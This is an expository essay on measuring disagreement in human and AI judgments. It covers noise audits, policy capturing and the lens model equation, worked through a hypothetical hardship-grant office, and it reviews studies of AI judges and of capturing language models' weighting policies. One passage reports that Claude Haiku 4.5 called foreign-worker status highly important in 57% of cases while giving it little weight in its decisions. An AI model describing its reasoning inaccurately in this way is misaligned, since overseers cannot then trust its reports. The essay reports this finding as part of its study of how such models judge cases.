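Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, used a more artificial design. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges in 1979 and asked them to sentence 16 invented offenders. Each case consisted of only seven facts, such as the offender's age, record and role in the crime. The researchers used extreme values of each fact and balanced them across the cases to estimate each fact's effect separately. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, who put the number of judges at 208, report that all the judges chose prison in only three of the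 16 cases.

The judges may have disagreed because they had so little information. Clancy and colleagues raised this possibility and answered that earlier research had found sentencing and parole decisions to depend on no more than about five factors. They still described their results as indicators, not precise measures, of disparity in real sentences. This doubt applies less to the 1974 study, because its judges read full reports. Neither study measured occasion noise. Clancy and colleagues illustrated it with a hypothetical judge who gives four years, then six, then two for the same case, and noted that leaving it out probably made their estimate of disparity too low.

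Researchers can also compare judges using real court records, which avoids invented cases but usually measures only level noise. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared federal judges with similar caseloads before and after sentencing guidelines took effect. The expected difference between two typical judges' average sentences fell from about 17% (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to about 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. This analysis would treat two judges with the same average as identical, even if one was harsher on fraud and the other on robbery.

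### Choosing a remedy

If most of the noise is level noise, caseworkers may be using the scale differently, and the office can give them a common scale, perhaps by having everyone work from the same few priced examples. In the table, if each caseworker's average moved to £800 and nothing else changed, the system variance would fall from 4.44 to 1.78. Sibony also recommends relative judgments, because people who disagree about whether an employee deserves a two or a four often agree about which of two employees is better.

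The usual advice for pattern noise is to write clearer rules about which facts count, or to split the judgment into parts that people assess separately. If C paid more on claim 3 because the household included a baby, the office has to decide whether a baby should raise an award. The 1974 study suggests that this may take many rules. Its last ten reports came in two versions that differed in one feature, such as whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. Judges disagreed about how to treat some of these features, but Partridge and Eldridge concluded that settling those disagreements would hardly reduce the overall disparity. Fitting a model to each caseworker's own decisions would help here, by showing which facts that caseworker responds to.

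Averaging independent judgments from different caseworkers reduces every kind of noise. Averaging four halves the standard deviation, so if the office had a large staff as noisy as these three, using four caseworkers per claim would cut system noise from £211 to £105, but it would also quadruple the reading. Averaging one caseworker's judgments from different days is easier to organise, but it reduces only occasion noise.

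A consistent algorithm would remove all three kinds of noise at once, but Sibony warns that it may also repeat a bias in the human decisions used to train it. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, similarly says that an algorithm used by a government agency can perpetuate discrimination through its inputs or the outcome it predicts, although he thinks a properly constructed one could help eliminate discrimination.

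The source of the noise should therefore affect what an office delegates. Suppose caseworkers disagree about two kinds of claim by the same amount. On one kind, they rank the claims identically but pay different amounts, so managers could choose a scale and an AI could then apply it. On the other kind, they disagree about which applicants deserve more, so an AI would have to take a side that the office hasn't chosen. A rule based on total disagreement would treat both kinds the same.

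### When variation is legitimate

Some critics think efforts to reduce noise undervalue discretion. *Noise* advises organisations to pick open-minded people who look for evidence against their first impressions, and also to tighten the rules. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, thinks these recommendations conflict, because tight rules could put such people off the job or stop them from using the qualities that got them hired. Even TRAC's *Seeing Justice Done*, which compares the sentences of 767 federal judges to expose differences between them, says its aim is not a "lockstep" system.

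Kahneman and Sibony reply that they object only to *unwanted* variation, and that judges should be interchangeable. They can also point to the design of the audit, in which everyone reads the same file. A judge who gives two robbers different sentences may be responding to real differences between them, but when sentences differ in an audit, the cause is the judge or the day. In the book, they also accept that removing all noise can cost too much, make decisions rigid or demoralise staff, and they sometimes prefer a general standard to a strict rule.

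A noise audit is a good answer to the claim that every case is unique, but a weaker one where the law leaves a question open. Clancy and colleagues asked judges what they wanted a sentence to achieve, offering deterrence and rehabilitation among the choices, because judges with different aims might sentence the same offender differently. A legislature might regard that difference as unwanted variation or as the discretion it meant to grant. The audit measures the variation, but somebody else has to decide whether it is noise.

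The writer Michael Blastland made a different objection, that removing noise can do harm when judgments share a bias. Suppose it takes £800 to stop an eviction, and caseworkers' awards average £700 but range from £500 to £900, so some tenants keep their homes. If every award were £700, the mean squared error would fall, but every tenant would be evicted. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein answer that decision-makers should first get the least noisy estimate they can, then adjust it for the risks they most want to avoid. That would work here only if someone noticed that £700 is too little.

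### What the audit can show without a right answer

None of the calculations for the three caseworkers used the correct award for any claim. Simple Justice's *the sound of uniqueness* (2021) quotes the authors' comparison with a bathroom scale. People can tell that a scale is noisy by stepping on it several times, even if they don't know their true weight.

An audit gives a lower bound on error, because mean squared error can't be smaller than noise squared. The three caseworkers' typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is therefore at least £211, whatever the right awards are.

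The audit can't set a maximum on error, because it misses any error that all the caseworkers share. It also can't identify who is wrong. C awards the most but may be the only one who has checked what a deposit costs this year, so a manager who made C match the others could be correcting the wrong person. The same problem arises on a larger scale with the sentencing guidelines. Judges' averages moved closer together, while the average sentence rose from about 29 months to about 35, as calculated from the percentages and months that Anderson and colleagues report. Their measure of disparity can't show whether the longer sentences were better.

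### Auditing AI benchmarks and AI judges

Developers score AI models on benchmarks, sets of questions with fixed answers. People usually supply those answers, so benchmarks can contain noise too. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) examined two benchmarks of everyday common sense. For the first, six people from the researchers' own organisations answered 2,379 prompts about topics such as camping and dental cleaning, some as true or false and others on a four-point scale. For the second, 244 paid online workers judged whether sentences such as "a dog plays volleyball" were plausible, with five workers per sentence.

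The paper's figures for pattern noise are not comparable with those in the book. Kejriwal and colleagues define it as the spread of the prompts' average answers, which would be 0.49 even if everyone agreed that 60 of 100 sentences were plausible and the other 40 were not. They point out this flaw and propose a modified version, but the book's pattern variance corresponds to the quantity they report as a residual. On a scale from 0 to 1, the square root of that residual ranges from 0.22 to 0.27 across the eight parts of the first benchmark, which is larger than level noise in every part (0.02 to 0.16). On the true-or-false prompts about camping, pattern noise made up nearly all the noise, and two people would have disagreed on about one prompt in seven.

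Level noise was lower with true-or-false answers than with the four-point scale on three of the four topics. The researchers converted the four-point answers to two categories before comparing the two formats, so this is some evidence that a simpler scale helps. The online study is harder to interpret because the workers chose how many sentences to judge and did not all see the same ones. A worker who happened to get many plausible sentences would look lenient. Level noise fell when the researchers kept only workers who had judged many sentences, but some of that fall would have happened anyway because luck affects an average less when it covers more sentences.

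All five workers agreed on 1,249 of the 2,000 sentences and split three to two on 254. Kejriwal and colleagues then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each level of agreement. It matched the workers' majority on 95% of the unanimous sentences, 90% of those with one dissenter and 70% of those that split three to two. Against the benchmark's published answers, the figures were 95%, 86% and 76%. Newer models would probably score higher, but the pattern favours delegating where people agree. Part of the drop comes from the reference answer, however, because where workers split three to two, one changed vote would have reversed the majority and changed whether ChatGPT's answer counted as correct.

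Researchers have since applied parts of the method to AI judges, which are language models that score other models' output. *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) describes an experiment in which three small open models scored 2,000 translations from German. To measure something like occasion noise, the researchers ran each judge five times and compared its answers with the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next word. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.072 for a Qwen model, 0.121 for a Mistral model and 0.346 for a Llama model. Taking the majority answer from the five runs reduced this by about a fifth for Qwen and Llama and a third for Mistral. Averaging five unrelated errors would have reduced it by more than half, so much of the difference was probably stable rather than random.

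A developer can remove occasion noise, the variation in a model's answers to identical text, by always using its most probable answer. An audit that only repeats identical text may then miss changes caused by wording. The locally run judges in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* always gave their most probable answer, but their verdicts still changed with the surface wording, most often when the researchers combined several kinds of alteration. An audit of an AI caseworker should therefore repeat claims both word for word and in different wording.

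AI judges disagree much more on some tasks than on others. In *SciIntBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether other models' responses respected the norms of research integrity, and they agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 responses. Agreement was lower, at 92.4%, for responses to covert prompts, where human annotators also agreed least. These figures exclude 1,052 responses, possibly harder than average, for which at least one judge gave no usable verdict. In *RAudit* (2026), by contrast, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 as the judge of identical responses moved three of five models into a different category of behaviour. GPT-5.2 is the stronger model, so some of that change may reflect better judgment.

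If an office assigned claims at random to several AI models, differences like these would be noise. Using one model for every claim would turn that model's peculiarities into a bias that repeating the audit could not detect. Detecting it requires cases with known answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong, both with and without seeing the correct answer. They also rated other answers twice, once alone and once alongside context from other models, to test whether that context changed the score.

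## Modelling how each person weighs the evidence

A noise audit can show that a caseworker treats some claims differently from colleagues, but not which facts make the difference. Policy capturing can identify those facts by using a rater's decisions to estimate how much weight the rater gives each one. It separately estimates how consistently the rater applies those weights. Two caseworkers may disagree because they weigh savings differently, or because they give savings the same weight but apply it inconsistently. The office has a policy to settle only in the first case.

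### From decisions to weights

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the usual steps. A researcher describes each case as a list of numerical facts and has a rater judge many cases. A regression then finds the weights on those facts that best reproduce the rater's judgments, and these weights are the rater's policy. The cases can be old files, but researchers who write their own can vary each fact separately.

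Suppose a caseworker sets awards for four claims that differ only in whether the tenant has an eviction date and whether a child lives in the home.

| | No child | Child |
|---|---|---|
| No eviction date | £400 | £500 |
| Eviction date | £1,000 | £1,300 |

An eviction date adds £600 to the award without a child and £800 with one, an average of £700. A child adds £100 without an eviction date and £300 with one, an average of £200. The policy that fits best starts at £350, adds £700 for an eviction date and adds £200 for a child. It predicts awards of £350, £550, £1,050 and £1,250, each £50 away from the real one. The caseworker's consistency is the correlation between the real and predicted awards, which is 0.99.

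The term "inconsistency" is a little misleading, because it can include views that a person applies consistently. The £50 misses might come from carelessness, but perhaps the caseworker thinks a child matters more when the family is about to lose its home, and would make the same four awards again next month. A formula that only adds up facts can't express that view, so the view counts as inconsistency. Repeating some claims, as a noise audit does to measure occasion noise, would help to distinguish carelessness from a consistent view. The problem may be small in practice. Earlier research summarised in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* found that simple additive formulas fit human judgments well and that more complicated patterns usually explain little of the variation. It also found that people with long experience of a task still differ a lot in their weights.

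### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model applies the same method to the truth. A researcher fits one formula that predicts the rater's judgments from the facts and another that predicts the reference answers from the same facts. An equation that Tucker published in 1964 then splits the rater's accuracy, meaning the correlation between the judgments and the reference answers, into parts:

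accuracy = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | Matching: the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, which is high when the rater weighs the facts as the truth requires |
| Re | Predictability: how closely the best formula can predict the reference answers from these facts |
| Rs | Consistency: how closely the rater's own formula predicts the rater's judgments |
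| C | Unmodelled knowledge: the correlation between what the two formulas miss |

Each formula divides its target into a part the facts predict and a leftover. If the judgments and the reference answers both have a standard deviation of 1, the predicted parts have standard deviations of Rs and Re, and the leftovers have √(1 − Rs²) and √(1 − Re²). Regression makes the leftovers uncorrelated with the facts, so the predicted parts can correlate only with each other, which gives the first term, and the leftovers only with each other, which gives the second. C is above zero if the rater knows something useful that isn't among the listed facts, or combines those facts in a way a sum can't capture.

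The equation also works for two raters, with the second rater's judgments in place of the reference answers. If the parts of their judgments that their models don't explain are uncorrelated, the correlation between the two raters' judgments is G × Rs × Rs, with one Rs for each rater.

If two caseworkers have exactly the same policy (G = 1) and each has a consistency of 0.7, their awards correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. An office that saw this figure might wrongly conclude that they hold different views about who deserves help.

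Two caseworkers who share a policy and each apply it with a consistency of 0.95 will make awards that correlate at 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. If their policy matches the truth badly (G = 0.3) and the facts predict the right awards fairly well (Re = 0.8), each caseworker's accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.23. If the erratic pair's policy had a G of 0.9 on the same claims, each of them would have an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The erratic pair would agree much less but be more than twice as accurate, so a rule of delegating where agreement is high would pick the wrong pair's claims.

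Correlations ignore differences in level, so the office still needs the noise audit to find level noise.

### When a model of the rater beats the rater

A formula fitted to a rater's judgments can replace the rater. It applies the same weights every time, so Rs becomes 1, but it loses the rater's unmodelled knowledge, so the second term disappears and accuracy becomes G × Re. Using the formula raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.72 for the erratic caseworkers, but only from 0.23 to 0.24 for the steady pair with the bad policy.

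Goldberg studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged, from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. He fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgments without using the patients' real diagnoses. For 86% of the psychologists, the formula was more accurate than the psychologist's own judgments. When Goldberg fitted the formulas on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate 72% of the time.

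The typical gain in accuracy was small, from 0.28 to 0.31. The average psychologist had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46 and Rs = 0.77. According to the equation, perfect consistency would have added about 0.07 to accuracy, but the formula also left out unmodelled knowledge that had contributed about 0.05.

Averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists did better, with an accuracy of 0.35. A formula fitted to that average had an accuracy of 0.33, slightly lower, but using it would spare 28 or 29 people from reading every file. Goldberg quotes a warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if raters share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. He proposed the method only for situations where nobody can collect reference answers, which is roughly the grant office's position.

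Later research found gains of this kind on many tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined lens model statistics from 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The version published the next year, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), counts 249 tasks. The 2007 averages were:

| | All tasks | Novice raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
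| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Predictability (Re) | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency (Rs) | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unmodelled knowledge (C) | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy of the model of the rater | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The model beats the average rater by 0.09 but hardly beats the experts. Experts had much more unmodelled knowledge than novices, which nearly made up for the experts' inconsistency. An office with experienced staff should therefore expect less from this kind of automation than the overall average suggests. However, the expert column covers only 27 tasks, which were also harder to predict. Karelaia and Hogarth's other findings agree with Camerer's 1981 account, in which the model has the largest advantage when the outcome is predictable and the rater is less predictable than the outcome.

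These averages have weaknesses. Karelaia and Hogarth calculate the model's accuracy as G × Re, though they acknowledge that a proper test needs new cases, as in Goldberg's study. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, which covers 31 studies, argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for measurement error and similar faults, which may have distorted their estimates.

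### Formulas fitted to outcomes

An organisation that has reference answers can fit a formula to them directly, which corrects bad weights as well as inconsistency. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) compared formulas with expert judgment in 25 samples of employees and students. Some formulas used fitted weights and others added or averaged the scores. The experts always had roughly the same information as the formulas, and often more. A fitted formula looks better on the data used to fit it, so the middle column below adjusts for this, and the last column estimates how the formula would do on a new sample.

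| Outcome | Experts | Formula | Formula, new sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic results | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The formulas' advantage over experts is large for job performance, but on the stricter estimate it disappears for advancement and for academic results other than grades. Experts do not outperform the formulas in any row. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a wider review of studies of health and behaviour by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33 to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. Formulas therefore usually match experts or do modestly better, and occasionally do much better.

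Kuncel and colleagues conclude that experts are good at collecting information but worse at combining it. That suggests partial delegation, in which caseworkers interview applicants and record the facts, and a formula sets the award.

### How much consistency achieves by itself

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, used deliberately arbitrary weights to try to separate the effect of consistency from the effect of good weights. They had records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists had rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated job performance.

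The researchers drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and used the same seven to score every candidate. They repeated this 10,000 times. In a second simulation, they drew new weights for each candidate, so that the scoring was arbitrary and inconsistent. The correlations with later job performance were:

| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s | Company B, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
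| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, same for all (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Using one set of random weights for all candidates, instead of a new set for each, raised accuracy by 0.09 to 0.18. Replacing those fixed random weights with the best-fitting weights added only 0.06 or 0.07, and this probably overstates the gain, because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the best-fitting weights on the same candidates. The fixed random weights were more accurate than the psychologists in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run at Company B.

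This result doesn't show that each psychologist was erratic. Each set of records covered 23 to 30 psychologists, and Yu and Kuncel had too few cases per person to analyse them separately. Even if each psychologist had applied their own policy consistently, differences between those policies would have made the pooled ratings look inconsistent. The formula also depended on the psychologists, because it added up seven ratings they had made.

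Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had reported a similar result in 1974. On five tasks, formulas with fixed random weights matched or beat human judges on average. In 1979, Dawes's *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* defended using such crude formulas for important social decisions, and discussed using equal weights to choose a bullet for the Denver police.

These results all depend on the weights having the right sign, even if their sizes are wrong. Yu and Kuncel allowed only positive weights, because nobody doubted that better leadership counted in a candidate's favour. The caseworkers who split over funeral savings have no such agreement about which way the savings count. If a formula treats a fact as a reason to refuse when it is a reason to pay, applying it consistently repeats the mistake on every claim.

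### Rare facts, artificial cases and facts that go together

A formula can miss facts that are rare but decisive. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema tonight, but they broke a leg this morning, so the prediction is wrong. Similarly, a hardship claim might mention that the applicant is fleeing a violent partner, which a formula built from rent, savings and household size would not account for.

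Yu and Kuncel answer that such facts are rare by definition and that people see broken legs where there are none, so over many cases mistaken overrides outnumber helpful ones. This is a good answer about averages, but an office may care much more about wrongly refusing the applicant in danger than about overpaying several others by £50. Karelaia and Hogarth note that the lens model's statistics treat errors in both directions alike. As one compromise, Kuncel and colleagues suggest letting experts make limited adjustments to the formula's score and recording the reason for each departure, so that the organisation can later check whether the departures helped. That check would also test Kahneman's claim that people override algorithms too often.

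Most of the tasks in Karelaia and Hogarth's collection were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three facts. Matching averaged 0.88 on those small tasks and 0.71 on tasks with more facts, and every field study had more than three. The model's lead over the rater was smaller in the field (0.06) than in the laboratory (0.10). On tasks with more than three facts, raters' accuracy was 0.62 when they had to work out the facts themselves and 0.46 when the researchers supplied the values. Caseworkers have to find the facts in letters and bank statements, so studies that give them a list may underestimate their accuracy.

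Correlated facts are a harder problem. Large rent arrears and eviction dates usually occur together. Suppose their correlation is 0.9, and one caseworker responds only to the arrears while another responds only to the eviction date. If both are perfectly consistent, their awards will correlate at 0.9 even though their policies have no fact in common. The disagreement appears only when one fact occurs without the other, for instance when a landlord who wants to sell the flat evicts a tenant who owes nothing. Regression on old files can't reliably show which fact a caseworker is using. Researchers can write cases in which the facts vary independently, but some of these look odd, and people may not treat them as they treat real ones. People may also switch between facts that carry the same information, which a single set of weights can't represent.

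An office could do both by first fitting policies to old files, then writing a few dozen claims that separate the facts it still can't tell apart.

### Capturing the policies of language models

A language model reads the whole file, so it may respond to a rare fact that nobody thought to list. The disadvantage is that the weight it gives each fact isn't written down, but researchers can estimate these weights from its decisions, as they do with people.

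In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared how ten AI models and the European Court of Human Rights weighed the evidence in 1,000 of the court's decisions on the right to a fair trial. They described each case by 45 yes-or-no features, such as whether it involved a long delay, and fitted one set of weights to the court's decisions and one to each model's. They compared the sets using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in the same proportions, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Similarity to the court ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini, two models from the same developer. Neither a model's price nor its general benchmark scores predicted its similarity to the court. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also reached the court's verdict more often.

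GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the features, which may have helped its score. The features capture only part of the court's reasoning. Given one case where the court found a violation and one where it didn't, the formula fitted to the court ranked them correctly about 71% of the time.

Telling a model the court's policy helped if the model initially matched the court poorly. GPT-5.4-nano rose from −0.21 to about 0.70 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from −0.06 to about 0.63, while the models that already matched the court hardly changed. This is encouraging for an organisation that can state its policy.

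The same method worked badly on a German bank's old credit ratings. Five models agreed with the bank on 44 to 54% of applicants, where a coin toss would give 50%, and their weights were nearly unrelated to the bank's. Yet the models were very predictable. Given one applicant a model approved and one it refused, a formula ranked the approved applicant higher at least 90% of the time, compared with 78% for the bank's own ratings. Like the steady caseworkers, the models consistently applied a badly matched policy. Their policies also differed. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of the applicants and GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%, although their accuracy was similar.

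Telling the models the bank's policy changed their weights only slightly. They relied more on facts such as the length of the loan, but gave no more weight to whether the applicant was a foreign worker, which the bank had counted. Weller and Barkett can't say whether this is because the models tend to avoid discrimination or because they are bad at adopting an unfamiliar policy. If the models were avoiding discrimination, many people would welcome that, and a bank would be wrong to want its old practice reproduced exactly.

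The models did not reliably describe how they weighed the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 57% of cases but gave it little weight in its decisions. An office that wants to know an AI's policy should vary the facts and see how the decisions change, rather than ask the AI to explain itself.

Varying even one fact can reveal a difference between how people and a model judge a case. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models judged whether a man and a woman were equally likely to fit a description, in scenarios that differed only in a profession. For each profession, between 36% and 42% of people said the likelihoods differed. Claude said so in 61% of trials about a firefighter, 1% about a construction worker and none about a butcher. The profession had a large effect on Claude's answers and almost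 none on people's, which testing firefighters alone would not have shown.

### Inconsistency or conflicting weights

For delegation, the most useful result of policy capturing is an estimate of how closely two raters' policies agree once their inconsistency is removed. Goldberg describes a proposal by the psychologist James Naylor and colleagues to correlate the predictions of the raters' formulas instead of their actual judgments. If the parts of their judgments that the formulas don't explain are uncorrelated, dividing the observed correlation by the product of the two raters' consistencies gives the same figure.

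Suppose the caseworkers' awards correlate at 0.49 on two kinds of claim:

| | Rent claims | Funeral claims |
|---|---|---|
| Observed correlation | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Consistency of each caseworker | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Correlation between policies | 0.49 / 0.49 = 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.90 = 0.54 |

The caseworkers share one policy on rent claims but apply it inconsistently. This favours automation, because an AI that applied the policy consistently would not favour one caseworker's policy over another's. On funeral claims, different caseworkers consistently follow different policies, so the office should choose one before it delegates any of these claims.

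Fitting a single model to everybody's decisions doesn't avoid that choice. Suppose an applicant needs £1,000 and has £500 saved for a parent's funeral. Six caseworkers ignore the savings and award £1,000, and four deduct them and award £500. A model of the average would award £800 by deducting 40% of the funeral savings, a rule nobody in the office supports.

People can share a bad policy. The steady pair with an accuracy of 0.23 would score 1.00 on this test, and real professions have confidently agreed on things that turned out to be false. Before automating the rent claims, the office should check the captured weights against whatever reference answers it can get, even for a small sample. It should also capture the AI's weights on the same claims, because an AI that has been told the policy may not follow it.

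## Finding out why people disagree

Policy capturing can show that two caseworkers consistently treat funeral savings differently, but not why. One may have misread the guidance, or both may have read it correctly but disagree about what a hardship grant should achieve. The office would respond differently to each cause, so it needs to know which one applies before it uses the disagreement to decide what to delegate.

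*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, groups the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the material, the task or the rater, and notes that they can interact. When deciding what to delegate, it helps to separate five causes, because each has its own test. Suppose an applicant with rent arrears has £1,500 set aside for a parent's funeral, and the ten caseworkers split six to four in favour of paying.

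| Cause | How it could arise in this claim | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Someone missed the note explaining the savings | Ask the same caseworkers again a month later | Individuals change their own answers |
| Missing information | The file doesn't show whether the applicant already owes the funeral bill | Add the undertaker's invoice | The split narrows |
| Unclear rule | The guidance says "savings" without saying whether money set aside counts | Rewrite the guidance and re-measure | The split narrows, on new claims too |
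| Two readings | The landlord's letter could be an eviction threat or a routine reminder | Let the caseworkers discuss it | Each side accepts that the other reading is possible |
| Difference in values | Some think a decent funeral is a basic need, and others think rent comes first | Compare groups of caseworkers | The split follows the group and survives the other tests |

A single split can have several causes. Of the four who refused, one may have missed the note, another may have assumed that the applicant could still cancel the funeral, and two may object to the payment on principle. The office should run the tests on all ten caseworkers, because the six who approved can also make mistakes, and retesting only the four who refused could only increase the majority.

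### Asking the same person again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people choose between two chatbot replies to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one that used stored information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called a reply "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

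Stronger preferences would plausibly last longer, but with so few comparisons a 15-point gap could easily be chance. Some of the other 32% may also have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Still, the researchers picked pairs of replies that differed substantially, so people might be even less consistent on ordinary pairs.

A repeat rate of 68% limits how much agreement to expect between different people. Suppose a rater chooses reply A on 80% of days and reply B on the rest. The chance of the same answer on two days is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with these same odds would also agree with each other 68% of the time, so a developer could see them disagree on about a third of comparisons even though their tastes are identical.

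More generally, if two caseworkers would approve a claim with probabilities p and q, and each decision is independent of the others, then:

average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

The right-hand side is zero when the two have the same leaning. If caseworkers repeat their own decisions on 90% of funeral claims but match each other on only 60%, the 30-point gap comes from lasting differences between them, which would count as level noise or stable pattern noise in a noise audit. The gap overstates these differences if caseworkers remember their first answers.

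Some studies have found lasting differences between people's judgments. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators scored the same images again after five months. Their scores correlated at 0.788 with their own earlier ones, significantly more than with other people's. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They agreed with each other much less about meaning (a correlation of 0.445) than about form (0.688). When they judged 24 pairs again, they repeated their exact score 19 times for meaning and 18 times for form. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that slips don't explain the extra disagreement about meaning.

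Repeating a question also exposes people who never had an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers who train models on human feedback often mistake these people's answers for values. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange, in which a chatbot returned a user's "Hello", at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had changed their score for an identical reply by at least 15 points. In 57% of the cases, they thought the content gave no plausible basis for a preference. In another 32%, people could reasonably judge the reply in more than one way. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

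Unstable answers don't necessarily cancel out. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may be an artefact, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

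The repeat test misses anyone who misreads the task in the same way every time. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look reliable, even if another rater takes it to mean "emotionally supportive".

### Supplying facts and rewriting the rule

Whether a chatbot gave a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on who asked, and raters usually don't know. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) supplied the missing context as invented follow-up questions and answers, such as whether the user had high blood pressure. With this context, human raters' agreement about which of two responses was better rose by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points, and AI judges' agreement rose by 3 to 10. In some comparisons, the context changed which model ranked higher.

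The gain for people is small, and supplying the missing facts may not account for all of it. Raters who saw the context also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing, so they had a checklist as well as more information. If an office adds an invoice to the file and changes the form at the same time, it won't know which change affected the decisions.

Facts can also increase disagreement. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) used an annotation tool that measures how ambiguous each person finds an item and how much people disagree with one another as separate quantities. They tested it on two tasks, rating the similarity of word pairs and the toxicity of online comments. Extra context reduced ambiguity among the most ambiguous tenth of items by 21% on one task and 26% on the other. But disagreement between people rose by 2% to 4% when they added context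 to every item. After learning that the funeral will cost £6,000, one caseworker may become surer that the office should pay, and another surer that it shouldn't.

Chen and Zhang had people discuss the disagreement over the most disputed tenth of items and turned the results into written guidelines, which reduced disagreement by 22% for word similarity and 11% for toxicity. The PhD students in Nakamura and colleagues' study also agreed more after they clarified a vague set of coding instructions. An office copying Chen and Zhang's method should re-measure some disputed claims under the old guidance for comparison, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme on a second measurement even if nothing has changed. It should also try the new guidance on fresh claims, because a rule written around one claim may fix only that claim.

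### Causes of disagreement in preference labels

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of preference labels, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Three to five people judged each pair. They disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. The researchers read samples of the disputed pairs and sorted the likely causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

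| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows different valid interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
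| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

One request in the first row was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (a database program). One response described itself as a server, and the other acted like one by printing a command prompt. Rewriting the raters' instructions wouldn't settle which response the user wanted. The errors in the last row are the AI's, and raters may disagree about them because some missed the mistake or thought it mattered less than others did.

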